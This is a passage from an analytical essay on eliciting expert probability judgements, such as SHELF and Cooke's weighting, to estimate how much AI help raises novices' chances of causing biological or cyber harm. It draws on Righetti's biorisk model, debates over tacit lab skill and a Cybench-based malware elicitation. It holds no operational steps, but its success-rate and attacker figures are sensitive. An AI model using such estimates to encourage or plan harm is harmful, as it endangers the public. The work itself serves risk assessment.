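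In the Sheffield framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, experts agree on a single distribution. They first read a shared file of evidence and practise on a trial question. Each then privately writes down plausible limits, a median and quartiles, which split the probability on each side of the median in half. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers, shows the curves together and leads a discussion. The group then chooses a distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to them. The facilitator tells them what it implies, for example a 1 in 20 chance that over 300 beginners succeed, and they adjust it until they accept the implications.

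SHELF gives the experts a chance to reject a curve that goes beyond what they believe. But it depends heavily on the facilitator, and a single agreed curve can hide a disagreement that a decision-maker would want to know about, so a developer using SHELF should publish each expert's private curve alongside the agreed one.

### Weighting experts by known answers

Delphi, IDEA and SHELF can all produce a polished answer from people who are poor judges of their own uncertainty. Roger Cooke's classical model tests for this by adding seed questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, to the target questions. The experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question, and the analyst weights each expert by how well they did on the seed questions.

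The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the true answer should fall into these intervals with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let *s* be the shares of the *N* seed answers that actually fell into each. The calibration score is

*C* = P(χ²₃ > 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ))

The sum measures how far the observed shares are from the ideal ones, and empty intervals add zero to it. If the expert is calibrated and there are many seeds, 2*N* times the sum approximately follows χ²₃, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. *C* is thus the chance that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Aspinall (2013) describes it in *expert elicitation procedure* as a test of the hypothesis "This expert is well calibrated".

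With 20 seed questions, a calibrated expert can expect about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to fall in the four intervals. An expert who gets 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might get 4, 6, 6 and 4 and score 0.006.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke adds an information score:

*I* = average over questions of Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

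Here *r*ᵢ is the share of a background range that the expert's interval *i* covers. For each question, the analyst sets this range to contain every expert's answers and the true answer, if there is one, plus a margin at each end, usually 10 percent. For quantities that span several powers of ten, the analyst measures the shares on a logarithmic scale. Narrow intervals give a high *I*. The expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, or zero if *C* is below a chosen cut-off. Because *C* can vary by a factor of hundreds and *I* usually varies much less, narrow intervals seldom make up for an overconfident expert's low *C*.

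The calibration score does not depend on where in an interval the true answer falls, so a near miss counts the same as a large one. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applied five measures of accuracy to 6,864 estimates from 49 studies that used Cooke's model and found that the measures behaved differently. An expert's weight can therefore depend on the analyst's choice of measure as well as on the expert's answers.

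Good seed questions about novices are hard to find. Hanea and Nane prefer questions from the same subject whose answers will appear soon after the elicitation, and they treat old data from a neighbouring subject as a last resort. In one of their examples, analysts studying a new combination of parasite and oyster had to use seed questions about other such combinations. For novices, the best seed questions might come from laboratory trials that are finished but unpublished, such as "Of 76 people without AI, how many completed the task in eight weeks?" These would test an expert's sense of what beginners can do with supplied materials, but not whether the expert knows how long a novice would persist alone. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one type of task carries over to another.

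Seed questions also take time. A panel might need to answer 15 questions to fill in the uplift model: four points on each of the two success curves, four on the effort distribution, and one each for the number of attempts, the damage and the rate of requests. Hemming and colleagues advise asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of meetings. Adding 10 seed questions would bring the total to 25, so the panel would need a second day.

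### Fitting the curve

After rescaling, the teacher's best guess is 5 percent, and she is 80 percent sure that the true value is between 1 and 25 percent. If the remaining 20 percent is split evenly above and below that range, 1 and 25 percent are her 10th and 90th percentiles. The analyst needs a full distribution, but the teacher has said nothing about its shape.

A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits quantities that experts think about in multiples. It fits answers of 1, 5 and 25 percent exactly if the best guess is a median, because each answer is five times the one before. Two numbers define it. The median, *m*, is 5 percent. The spread, σ, is ln(25/5)/1.28, or about 1.26, where 1.28 is the distance from the middle of a standard bell curve to its 90th percentile. The mean is *m* × exp(σ²/2), or 11 percent.

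The mean is more than double the best guess because the curve has a long upper tail. The tail extends past 100 percent, which is impossible for a probability, and values in that range contribute about an eighth of the 11 percent mean. Replacing every value above 100 percent with 100 percent still gives a mean of 10.4 percent.

A beta distribution avoids the problem because it stays between 0 and 100 percent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses it for probabilities. A beta distribution with the same 10th and 90th percentiles also has a mean of about 11 percent, but the two distributions differ beyond the points the teacher gave. The 99th percentile is 93 percent for the log-normal and about 45 percent for the beta. Nobody asked the teacher whether there was a 1 in 100 chance that nearly every beginner would succeed, so the choice of distribution determined the answer.

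The beta curve does not match her best guess of 5 percent either. Its median is close to 8 percent, and its most likely value is zero. Whether this matters depends on what she meant by "best guess". Hemming and colleagues deliberately leave the term undefined, so it could be a mean, a median or the most likely value. If she meant the mean, a risk calculation should use 5 percent, not 11. Hemming and colleagues point out that the basic protocol was not designed to produce a distribution, and that nobody has yet developed and tested a standard way of fitting one to its answers.

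A log-normal also fits the typical 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles from Righetti's survey (0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent a year). Its mean is about 0.27 percent, so multiplying the median by the number of deaths would give little more than a third of the expected toll this curve implies.

Experts are also tempted to give zero as their 5th percentile for rare events. Hanea and Nane report that analysts usually add a tiny amount, such as 10⁻⁸, to make the mathematics work. This can distort the upper tail if the analyst then fits a log-normal through the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the 95th percentile is 1 percent, lowering the 5th percentile from 0.01 percent to a probability of 10⁻⁸ raises the 99th percentile from 2.6 percent to 17.5 percent. The expert meant that success might be practically impossible, but the fitted curve makes a high chance of success more plausible. It would be better to ask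 her whether she means 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million.

The tail of a duration distribution determines how many people are expected to make very long attempts. If 5 percent of boatbuilders stop within three weeks and 95 percent stop within four years, a log-normal distribution implies that about 1.5 percent are still working after eight years. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* fits unbounded quantities with a PERT distribution, a stretched beta that has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m*, a highest value *b* and a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. If *b* is six years, this distribution implies that nobody is still working after eight. The long attempts may contribute much of the uplift, so a researcher should ask directly how many of 1,000 beginners would still be building after eight years.

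Cooke's model usually spreads the probability evenly within each of the expert's intervals, on an ordinary or logarithmic scale, instead of fitting a family of distributions. Hanea and Nane favour this because a fitted family adds information that the expert may not agree with. The tail still depends on assumptions, because the top 5 percent of the probability lies between the expert's 95th percentile and the end of the background range, and the analyst chose the rule that set that end.

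### Combining the experts

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that a beginner succeeds within a year at 0.1, 1 and 20 percent. The mean is 7.0 percent and the median is 1 percent. A third option is the geometric mean of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The experts' odds are 0.001, 0.0101 and 0.25. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives 0.0136, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.3 percent.

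The table shows what happens if one expert's answer changes.

| Rule | 0.1, 1 and 20% | Highest answer becomes 40% | Lowest answer becomes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0% | 13.7% | 7.0% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.3% |

The mean treats each expert as equally likely to be the one who is right. Almost all of the 7.0 percent comes from the expert who said 20 percent, and it hardly matters whether the lowest answer is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The median uses only the order of the answers, which makes sense if the extreme ones are likely to be mistakes. The geometric mean of odds treats the answers as noisy readings of one true value, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It uses odds because a geometric mean of probabilities gives different results depending on whether the question is about success or failure. The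 geometric mean of the chances of success is 1.3 percent, but the geometric mean of the chances of failure is 92.5 percent, which leaves 7.5 percent for success.

If each expert is equally likely to be right, expected harm should be calculated from the mean of their forecasts. The three experts expect 1, 10 and 200 boats from 1,000 beginners, so the mean is about 70. A harbour with moorings for only 10 boats, the median forecast, would be far too small if the third expert were right. Expected deaths are averaged in the same way, so with these numbers a developer that used the median or the geometric mean would understate the expected toll by a factor of five or more.

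One careless answer can dominate a mean. Hemming and colleagues describe experts estimating the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. All but one said 0.5 or less, yet the first-round mean was 10.16. After discussion, three people revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, close to the true figure of 0.14. The median would have given a sensible answer in the first round, but only by ignoring the outlier, who might have known something. It seems better to find out why an expert gave an outlying estimate, and to use the mean if the reason holds up under questioning.

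Cooke's weights can matter more than the choice between these rules. Suppose two of the three experts have the calibration score of 0.62 from the earlier example, and the third, who said 20 percent, has a score of 0.006 but is twice as informative. The weighted mean then falls from 7.0 to 0.7 percent. If instead the expert who said 20 percent has the score of 0.62 and the other two have 0.006, it rises to 19 percent. These results differ by a factor of 26 because of scores on 20 seed questions, so the seed questions need to resemble the target question.

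When experts give ranges, the analyst can average their percentiles or mix their whole distributions. Suppose one expert's 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.1 and 1 percent, and another's are 10 and 40 percent. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of about 5 to 20 percent, which excludes everything the first expert considers likely. A mixture keeps both views by giving each expert's distribution half the weight. Hemming and colleagues average percentiles because the method is quick and participants understand it, but they acknowledge that it performed worse than combining fitted distributions in two large comparisons, which drew on up to 73 studies. Averaging every percentile of the full distributions gives the same mean as the mixture but a narrower spread. The choice therefore affects a claim such as "we are 95 percent sure that the risk is below the threshold" more than it affects expected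 harm.

Righetti instead reports the median of his reviewers' answers at each percentile. The median describes a typical reviewer well, but it can be far below the average if a few reviewers were much more worried than the rest.

Averaging each input across experts before multiplying can produce an estimate far from what any of them believes. Suppose one expert expects 100 attempts a year, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, and another expects a single attempt with a 10 percent chance. Both expect 0.1 successes a year. An analyst who multiplies the average number of attempts (50.5) by the average chance of success (5.05 percent) gets 2.55 successes a year, about 25 times either expert's estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* avoids this by picking one expert at random in each run of its simulation and taking every input from that person.

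### Who counts as an expert on novices

A master boatbuilder knows what can go wrong with a hull but may have forgotten what it is like not to know how to sharpen a chisel. She could underestimate how often beginners fail at steps she finds trivial. She might also overestimate their failure rate if she assumes that a boat must meet her standards to float. An evening-class teacher may judge beginners better, but he sees only those who signed up for a class. Neither has much evidence about people who give up alone at home.

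Knowledge about novices who attempt large-scale harm is divided among different kinds of expert. Laboratory scientists know the technical task, people who train students know how beginners fail, and researchers who study terrorism or crime know something about persistence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that people who know both AI and biology may be scarcer than people who know both AI and cybersecurity. It adds superforecasters to the discussion to question the specialists' reasoning, whereas Righetti's five superforecasters gave their own estimates.

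Hemming and colleagues argue that age, publications and reputation are very poor guides to who will judge well. They would admit anyone who can understand the questions, and aim for 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds, though they expect only small gains beyond 6 to 12. A panel of a dozen virologists would be large enough but not varied enough. Where a problem spans several disciplines, Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels, each with its own seed questions. For the uplift model, this could mean one panel for the time-cost curve and another for the effort distribution. The two panels would need to talk to each other, because the first has to judge the success of the people the second expects to persist.

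### Reasons that experts cannot share

IDEA participants are told to consult any source and to talk to anyone outside the panel. An expert on a dangerous pathogen cannot safely do that. If she thinks novices would succeed more often than her colleagues believe, it may be because she knows of a shortcut that nobody should write down. The facilitator could restrict the discussion to people with security clearance, but the panel would then be smaller and less varied, and would probably exclude most superforecasters and evening-class teachers.

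The panel could instead share only numbers and harmless summaries, such as "I think one step is easier than most people assume". The others then have to decide how far to trust the expert who said this without seeing her evidence, much as in a Delphi study that leaves out the reasons. They may ignore her when she is right or follow her when she has misunderstood the question. In the starfish case, a facilitator could ask the outlier what they meant by the number.

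Clymer and colleagues note that a developer may give its red team substitute questions because the real ones are too dangerous to share. The same problem applies to the seed questions used to test experts, and a harmless substitute may not show which experts understand the dangerous task.

When the subject is dangerous, the experts' technical reasons are withheld, so outsiders can check less. Hemming and colleagues want the steps of every elicitation and each expert's final estimates published alongside the combined figure. A developer can still do most of this by publishing the wording of general questions, the anonymous answers, the fitted curves and the result under each aggregation rule. It could also let a few cleared reviewers from outside the company read the full record, including the technical reasons, and report whether the arguments support the numbers.

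## The chance that a novice succeeds without AI help

An expert estimating the no-AI time-cost curve might define a novice's success as completing the technical task, completing it undetected, or causing the harm.

### What counts as success

Technical success means completing the laboratory or engineering task in good conditions, with working equipment and no interference. Operational success also requires handling the practical work around the task, such as getting materials, setting up a workspace and avoiding notice. Even then, the harm may not follow, because what the novice has made may not work as intended.

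Righetti estimates that 1 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering would achieve technical success. Of those who could do the laboratory work, he estimates that about 26 percent would also get past the real-world obstacles, and that 20 percent of the resulting releases would grow into an epidemic. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.05 percent, or about 1 in 1,900. Quoting the 1 percent as a science graduate's chance of causing an epidemic would therefore overstate Righetti's estimate 19-fold. This mistake is easy to make because a laboratory trial measures technical success at best, but a headline about its result can sound like a statement about epidemics.

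Righetti's tables are also easy to misread, because they label the operational figure as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", while his text defines it as the share who succeed. If the label were right, the authorities would stop biology PhDs about twice as often as less trained people. The value for people without a PhD is 26 percent in some tables, 33 percent in another and 50 percent in the text. A log-normal curve through his stated range of 10 to 70 percent has a median of 26 percent and a mean of about 32 percent, so the two lower values may be the median and mean of the same curve. That doesn't explain the 50 percent, and using it instead of 26 percent would nearly double the estimate for novices.

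Forecasters looking at the same history disagree about what to count. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes this disagreement in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting exercise with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some participants wanted to base their estimates only on confirmed, successful uses of biological weapons. Others wanted to include attempts and suspected uses, or even cases in which someone would have used such a weapon if they could have obtained one. Most counted only events that would have met the question's criteria, so they started from a rate of zero on most of the questions about biological weapons. One team traced its disagreement about engineered pathogens to how hard it is to make one that is lethal enough and how likely anyone is to use it successfully once it exists.

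The words "without AI" are also ambiguous. Righetti's baseline is 2025, when anyone could already consult a chatbot. This baseline is useful to a developer who wants to know what a new system would add to existing tools, but less suitable for estimating the chance that a novice with only books and a search engine succeeds.

### Righetti's model

Righetti multiplies six numbers: how many people have enough money for an attempt, what share of them could complete the technical task, what share of those would also succeed operationally, what share would try in a given year, how likely a release is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die if it did. The table gives his central estimates for the first four, with 5th to 95th percentile ranges in brackets for the success rates. The bottom row is the product of the four figures above it.

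| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Technical success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Operational success, given technical success | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
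| Chance of a release per year | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

The bottom row adds up to a yearly chance of release of about 0.77 percent, or one release every 130 years. If a fifth of releases become epidemics, the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.15 percent, which is Righetti's headline figure.

Most of that risk comes from people who are not novices. Biology PhDs account for about 76 percent of it and science graduates for about 20 percent. Everyone else accounts for 3 percent, although they outnumber the PhDs by more than a thousand to one. The headline figure therefore overstates the risk from novices about fourfold if science graduates count as novices, and about thirtyfold if they don't. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience, which would probably include a physics graduate but exclude a biology graduate who had spent two summers in a laboratory.

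When Righetti wrote, he knew of no public trial of how well non-experts perform laboratory tasks, so he compared indirect estimates. An earlier panel of 12 experts had given novices a 0 to 5 percent chance and highly skilled people 55 to 75 percent. He also used a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median answers implied about 1 percent for science graduates and 11 percent for PhDs. Error rates in other kinds of skilled work, such as surgery, suggested about 0.02 percent for science graduates and 13 percent for PhDs. Righetti calls these figures highly uncertain and treats them as a sanity check. For science graduates, the check gave one-fiftieth of the survey's figure, so it hardly supports his estimate of 1 percent, which seems to depend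 mainly on the survey.

Righetti's 1 percent is also an average over people who give up at different times. The survey's median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8 percent chance of technical success after three months, 3.5 percent after six and 7 percent after twelve. These three points roughly trace the no-AI time-cost curve. The average is much lower than 7 percent because few people keep trying for a year, though Righetti calculates that the people who do would account for 63 percent of the successes. An analyst who used the 1 percent as the curve's value at twelve months would understate that value by a factor of seven. This would count giving up twice, because Clymer and colleagues' formula already weights the curve by how long attempts last.

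Righetti's figures for technical success are closer to means than to medians. For science graduates, a log-normal curve through his range of 0.1 to 4 percent has a mean of 1.2 percent and a median of 0.6 percent. But his figures for how many PhDs and science graduates would try are medians. Their ranges run from a tenth of the central figure to ten times it, and a log-normal curve through such a range has a mean about 2.7 times its median. Expected harm depends on means, so multiplying the table's figures would understate it. For everyone else, the least trained group, one of his summary tables gives 0.1 percent for technical success, double the 0.05 percent in his detailed table.

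### How eleven reviewers judged the estimates

Righetti ran his own survey of six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters in March and April 2025. He chose the experts by convenience but looked for people whose published views differed. The institute behind the larger survey recommended the superforecasters because they had given high-quality answers in it, and Righetti did not know their views. He paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400, and advised them to spend about five hours.

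The reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, then gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for each parameter. They did this for each group of people, in the baseline and in two scenarios with more capable AI. By default, the software fitted a log-normal curve to each pair of values. It then multiplied the parameters and showed the result to the reviewer, who gave a final 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each outcome. These could differ from the calculated result. Righetti circulated a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, alerted people who had made clear errors, and let all the reviewers revise their answers.

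Six parameters, three groups and three scenarios give as many as 54 ranges. A reviewer with five hours would have less than six minutes for each, even without counting the time needed to read the draft.

In several cases, two reviewers' ranges did not overlap. If one reviewer's 95th percentile is below another's 5th, the second is more than 95 percent sure that the answer lies in a range to which the first gives less than a 5 percent chance. At least one of them must be badly wrong, unless they understood the question differently.

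The group medians don't show these conflicts, and most were close to Righetti's ranges. The exceptions matter more for novices than for PhDs. For people with neither a biology PhD nor a science degree, the median expert put the chance of operational success between 5.5 and 40 percent, compared with Righetti's 10 to 70 percent. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought the chance of a release becoming an epidemic depends on who made the agent, whereas Righetti used 20 percent for everyone. If less trained people make less dangerous agents, as seems likely, his model overstates the harm from novices.

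The typical reviewer was less certain about questions further from the laboratory. The median 95th percentile was about 10 times the median 5th percentile for the number of people able to carry out the task, about 100 times for the yearly risk of an epidemic and about 1,000 times for expected deaths. These ranges show how unsure a typical reviewer was rather than how much the reviewers disagreed.

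If the sources of uncertainty are independent and roughly log-normal, learning exactly how many people are capable would narrow the range for epidemic risk from a factor of 100 to about 54, and the range for deaths from a factor of 1,000 to about 670. Under those assumptions, the squares of the uncertainties' widths add up when measured in orders of magnitude. The number of capable people is uncertain by one order of magnitude and epidemic risk by two, so the uncertainty about who would try and whether a release would spread is √(2² − 1²), or about 1.7 orders, which is a factor of about 54.

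#### Whether the draft swayed the reviewers

Righetti acknowledges that showing reviewers his draft made them better informed but risked anchoring them to his figures. Suppose a reviewer privately believes that 0.01 percent of science graduates would succeed, reads Righetti's 1 percent and reports 0.1 percent, which is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. If every reviewer moved halfway, private estimates that differed by a factor of 10,000 would differ by only a factor of 100 when reported, and the median would move towards his figure. Some of the reported ranges still did not overlap, so the draft did not eliminate disagreement, but the reviewers' private views may have differed even more.

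The respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey had not seen Righetti's estimates, so their answers should not be anchored to them. Their median answers imply about a 1 percent chance of success for science graduates, which matches his figure. But Righetti used that survey when he chose his figure, so the match is not independent confirmation. The survey also cannot directly check his estimate of epidemic risk, because its question covered an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, ten times his threshold, from any human cause, including governments and accidents. Righetti could have tested for anchoring by removing the numbers from half the drafts, although with eleven reviewers only a large effect would have been visible.

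### Whether hands-on skill blocks novices

Much of the disagreement about technical success concerns tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to put into words. A boatbuilder can tell from the sound of a plane that the blade needs sharpening, but a beginner won't learn that sound from a book. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their specialism. Others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources and courses.

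Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that written instructions always leave out part of what the writer knows. In one of her main examples, from the Soviet weapons programme, a Russian institute designed a weapon and sent extensive instructions and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not produce the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work alongside them. Even then, adapting the method to local equipment and conditions took three more years of testing, and production took five years in all. If a state facility with instructions and samples had this much trouble, a novice working alone should do far worse.

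She adds that some skill is unconscious, so experts can't explain it, and that some is spread across a team, so no single person has all of it. A novice also lacks the knowledge to notice when instructions are wrong. Olvera similarly argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, not from reading. Some of Righetti's interviewees observed that new students need months to carry out a procedure, even under supervision.

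Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects that most assessments look only at the first stage of making a weapon, although each later stage needs different skills and can ruin the work done so far. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) likewise describes access to biological knowledge as only one part of the chain that leads to harm. Even a correct estimate of technical success can therefore be a poor guide to a novice's chance of completing the whole chain.

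In October 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a reply to this kind of argument, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak. They accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but object to treating it and basic laboratory skill as a single barrier. They estimate that a novice can learn simple manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They put learning to follow a whole procedure reliably and recognise common failures at weeks to months, learning to adapt a procedure at months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure at years. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills, and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. They note that about 131,500 people received degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in the United States in 2022, and that 7,500 students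 a year, some of them still at school, enter an international competition to engineer biological systems.

Righetti's study adds two arguments on this side. Many of the cases cited as evidence for the barrier date from the 1980s and 1990s, and laboratory methods have become simpler since. People also vary greatly in talent. A 1 percent success rate means only one fast learner in a hundred, which is compatible with teachers' experience that a typical student takes years.

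Neither side's evidence quite fits a novice working alone. The Soviet plant was producing a weapon for a state, which takes more skills than a single laboratory task, so its difficulties may not apply to a smaller project. Most of the students that Jia and colleagues count had teachers and working laboratories, so Olvera would expect them to succeed, since she thinks mentors pass on the skill. A count of graduates also leaves out everyone who would have failed to learn the same things alone.

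A novice's chance of success depends mainly on which skills the easiest route to mass harm requires. If basic manual skills are enough, a lack of experience mainly delays the novice, and the chance of success starts to rise within months. If the route requires judgement that people acquire only by working beside experts, the chance stays near zero however long the novice works alone. The survey's median estimate, which rises from 0.8 percent at three months to 7 percent at twelve, lies between these views. But the estimates span several orders of magnitude even without the most extreme ones, so few experts may hold a view close to the median.

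Researchers can't easily resolve this in public, because they would have to describe the easiest route. Trials with novices can test part of it, but if AI fails to help them, that doesn't prove that hands-on skill was the obstacle. When Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalyzed the mid-2025 laboratory trial, they found that the AI tools often gave incorrect advice (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

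### Splitting an attempt into steps

Righetti splits an attempt into steps partly to show where experts disagree. Two experts might both put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.1 percent, one because she thinks many people could cause one but almost nobody would try, and the other because he thinks the reverse. If asked only for the total, they would appear to agree. But they should expect different effects from a new teaching tool that doubles the number of capable people without attracting anyone who already has the skill.

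People who estimate only a total may also give one that doesn't fit their beliefs about its parts. In the XPT, the median biorisk expert gave a 1 percent chance that an engineered pathogen causes human extinction by 2100, a hundred times the superforecasters' median of 0.01 percent. The two groups were much closer on specific pathways. Experts expected two attacks by non-state actors that kill more than 1,000 people by 2050, and superforecasters expected one. For attacks that kill more than 100,000, the experts' median was zero, slightly below the superforecasters'. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with those for the pathways, or that the experts had other pathways in mind. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey on extinction, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

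Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can introduce a large error if the steps aren't independent. Suppose that building a boat has three stages, and that 10 percent of 1,000 beginners pass a separate test of each stage. If the stages were independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 beginner in 1,000, would finish a boat. But suppose that 100 of the beginners are good with their hands and pass each stage 82 percent of the time, while the other 900 pass 2 percent of the time. The average pass rate at each stage is still 10 percent, but 0.82³, or about 55 of the 100 handy beginners, would finish a boat, and almost none of the others would. The overall success rate would be about 5.5 percent, 55 times the estimate that assumes independence.

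Multiplying the estimates for each stage gives the correct overall chance if each estimate is conditional on success in the earlier stages. Here, 10 percent of beginners pass the first stage. Most of those who pass are handy, so 68 percent of them pass the second stage, and 82 percent of those who are left pass the third. The overall chance is about 5.6 percent. An expert estimating the final stage therefore has to picture the people who would reach it, who may be very different from the average beginner.

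Righetti makes this correction for operational success. As a rough check, he treats four real-world obstacles as independent, each with a 30 percent chance of failure, which gives a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴) of overcoming all four. The historical figure is similar, with 10 of 48 recorded attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon succeeding (21 percent). Several reviewers of an earlier draft pointed out that anyone who had managed the laboratory work would probably be unusually capable or determined, so he raised his estimate by judgement, without modelling the correlation. He notes that little adjustment is needed if people succeed in the laboratory mostly by luck.

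The chance of success also depends on whether the novice can retry failed steps. One of Righetti's sanity checks assumes 14 difficult steps with a 3 percent chance of error at each, which gives a 65 percent chance of completing them all. If the person could repeat any failed step once, with the same chance of error, that would rise to almost 99 percent. A novice who fails because he doesn't understand what he is doing will gain much less from a second try.

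Other dependencies push the estimate the other way. Novices who work for a year or more are the most likely to succeed technically, but a longer project gives other people more time to notice it. Those who finish the technical work might therefore have a lower chance of operational success than novices in general. The number of steps a task is divided into can also distort the estimate. If an expert is reluctant to call anything more than 90 percent certain and gives each easy step a 90 percent chance, the same task has an estimated 59 percent chance of success when divided into 5 steps and 12 percent when divided into 20.

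An estimate that leaves out a necessary step will be too high, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticizes studies of the first stage for this. Omitting an alternative route makes the estimate too low. If a beginner has a 1 percent chance of building a boat from raw timber and a 5 percent chance of finishing one from a kit, an estimate for timber alone understates her overall chance of ending up with a boat by at least a factor of five. Righetti models one type of attack by one type of attacker, and suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from future AI systems.

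Righetti's reviewers could correct for these problems, because their final estimates did not have to match the product of their parameters. Several gave estimates that differed from the product, though Righetti found the model a good approximation overall. But the reviewers had just seen the product on the screen, and it may have anchored them too.

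## How experts adjust the estimate for AI help

Suppose an expert has estimated how many of 1,000 beginners would finish building a boat on their own. A researcher might then ask her, "If all 1,000 had an AI tutor that could pass the exam boatbuilding teachers take, how many would finish?" This question is conditional, so she can answer it without predicting whether any AI system will pass the exam.

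Forecasting when an AI system will pass a given test is separate from estimating how much such a system would help beginners. Suppose the expert expects 50 of the 1,000 beginners to succeed without the tutor and 80 with it, and sees a 40 percent chance that such a tutor will exist next year. Her forecast for next year is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50, or 62. A colleague who agrees about the tutor's value but sees a 90 percent chance that it will exist would forecast 77. If the researcher asked only for next year's total, the two would seem to disagree about how much AI helps beginners. A developer that has already tested its system needs only the conditional estimate, because it knows which tests the system passes.

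A conditional question should fix the date, because an expert who thinks no tutor will pass the exam before 2040 may otherwise picture the tools and workshops of 2040. The expert also has to infer what else a system that passes could do, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* asks experts to do. The paper defines the hardest task a system can solve as one the system solves more than nine times in ten, while mostly failing at anything harder.

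### Hacking puzzles and criminal groups

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a cybercrime group with an AI system's help is to succeed at creating and deploying malware, one step of an attack on a large company. The researchers described the system only by its performance on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. The experts considered five of the puzzles, assuming in turn that each was the hardest the system could solve. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. Every expert received the same baseline, a 25 percent chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated for another study.

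Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, but two could not attend and two left after an hour. The other seven answered every question. They had 15 minutes for each puzzle, including time to discuss it and revise their estimates. Two of the seven had misread the question, and Murray and colleagues excluded their answers, so the estimates for the three hardest puzzles come from five people.

The experts worked in two separate groups. These are the means of their revised estimates, calculated from the published individual answers:

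| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues put the chance of success at 30 to 35 percent with the systems of early 2025 and 40 to 65 percent with one that could solve nearly all of Cybench. The mean estimate for the hardest puzzle was 58 percent, but no expert gave an answer near it. The three in Group A said 70, 70 and 75 percent, and the two in Group B both said 38. Group A thought the AI would raise the chance of success by 47 percentage points, while Group B thought it would add 13. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a system this capable. Group B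 argued that a puzzle is an isolated problem, whereas real malware development involves many connected ones, and that few people know how to use AI well.

Discussion sometimes moved the groups' estimates further apart. For the fourth puzzle, the gap between their means grew from 18 to 25 percentage points, mainly because one member of Group A moved from 40 to 55 percent. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard a puzzle was to how closely it resembled a real network. With so few people, the final average may depend on who was in which group.

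The format may also have influenced the answers. Some participants felt pressure to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Nobody went below 25 percent, and an expert who thought the true baseline was 5 percent had no obvious way to say so.

Several participants asked how well the company was defended and how long the criminals had. The question set no time limit, which is a serious problem for using the answers in Clymer and colleagues' uplift model, because a chance of success can't be placed on a time-cost curve without a duration. If one expert pictured a month's work and another a year's, they could give very different answers and both be right. The question also assumed that the criminals had full access to the AI system, so the answers apply to an assistant without safeguards.

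### Fifty estimates for one attack

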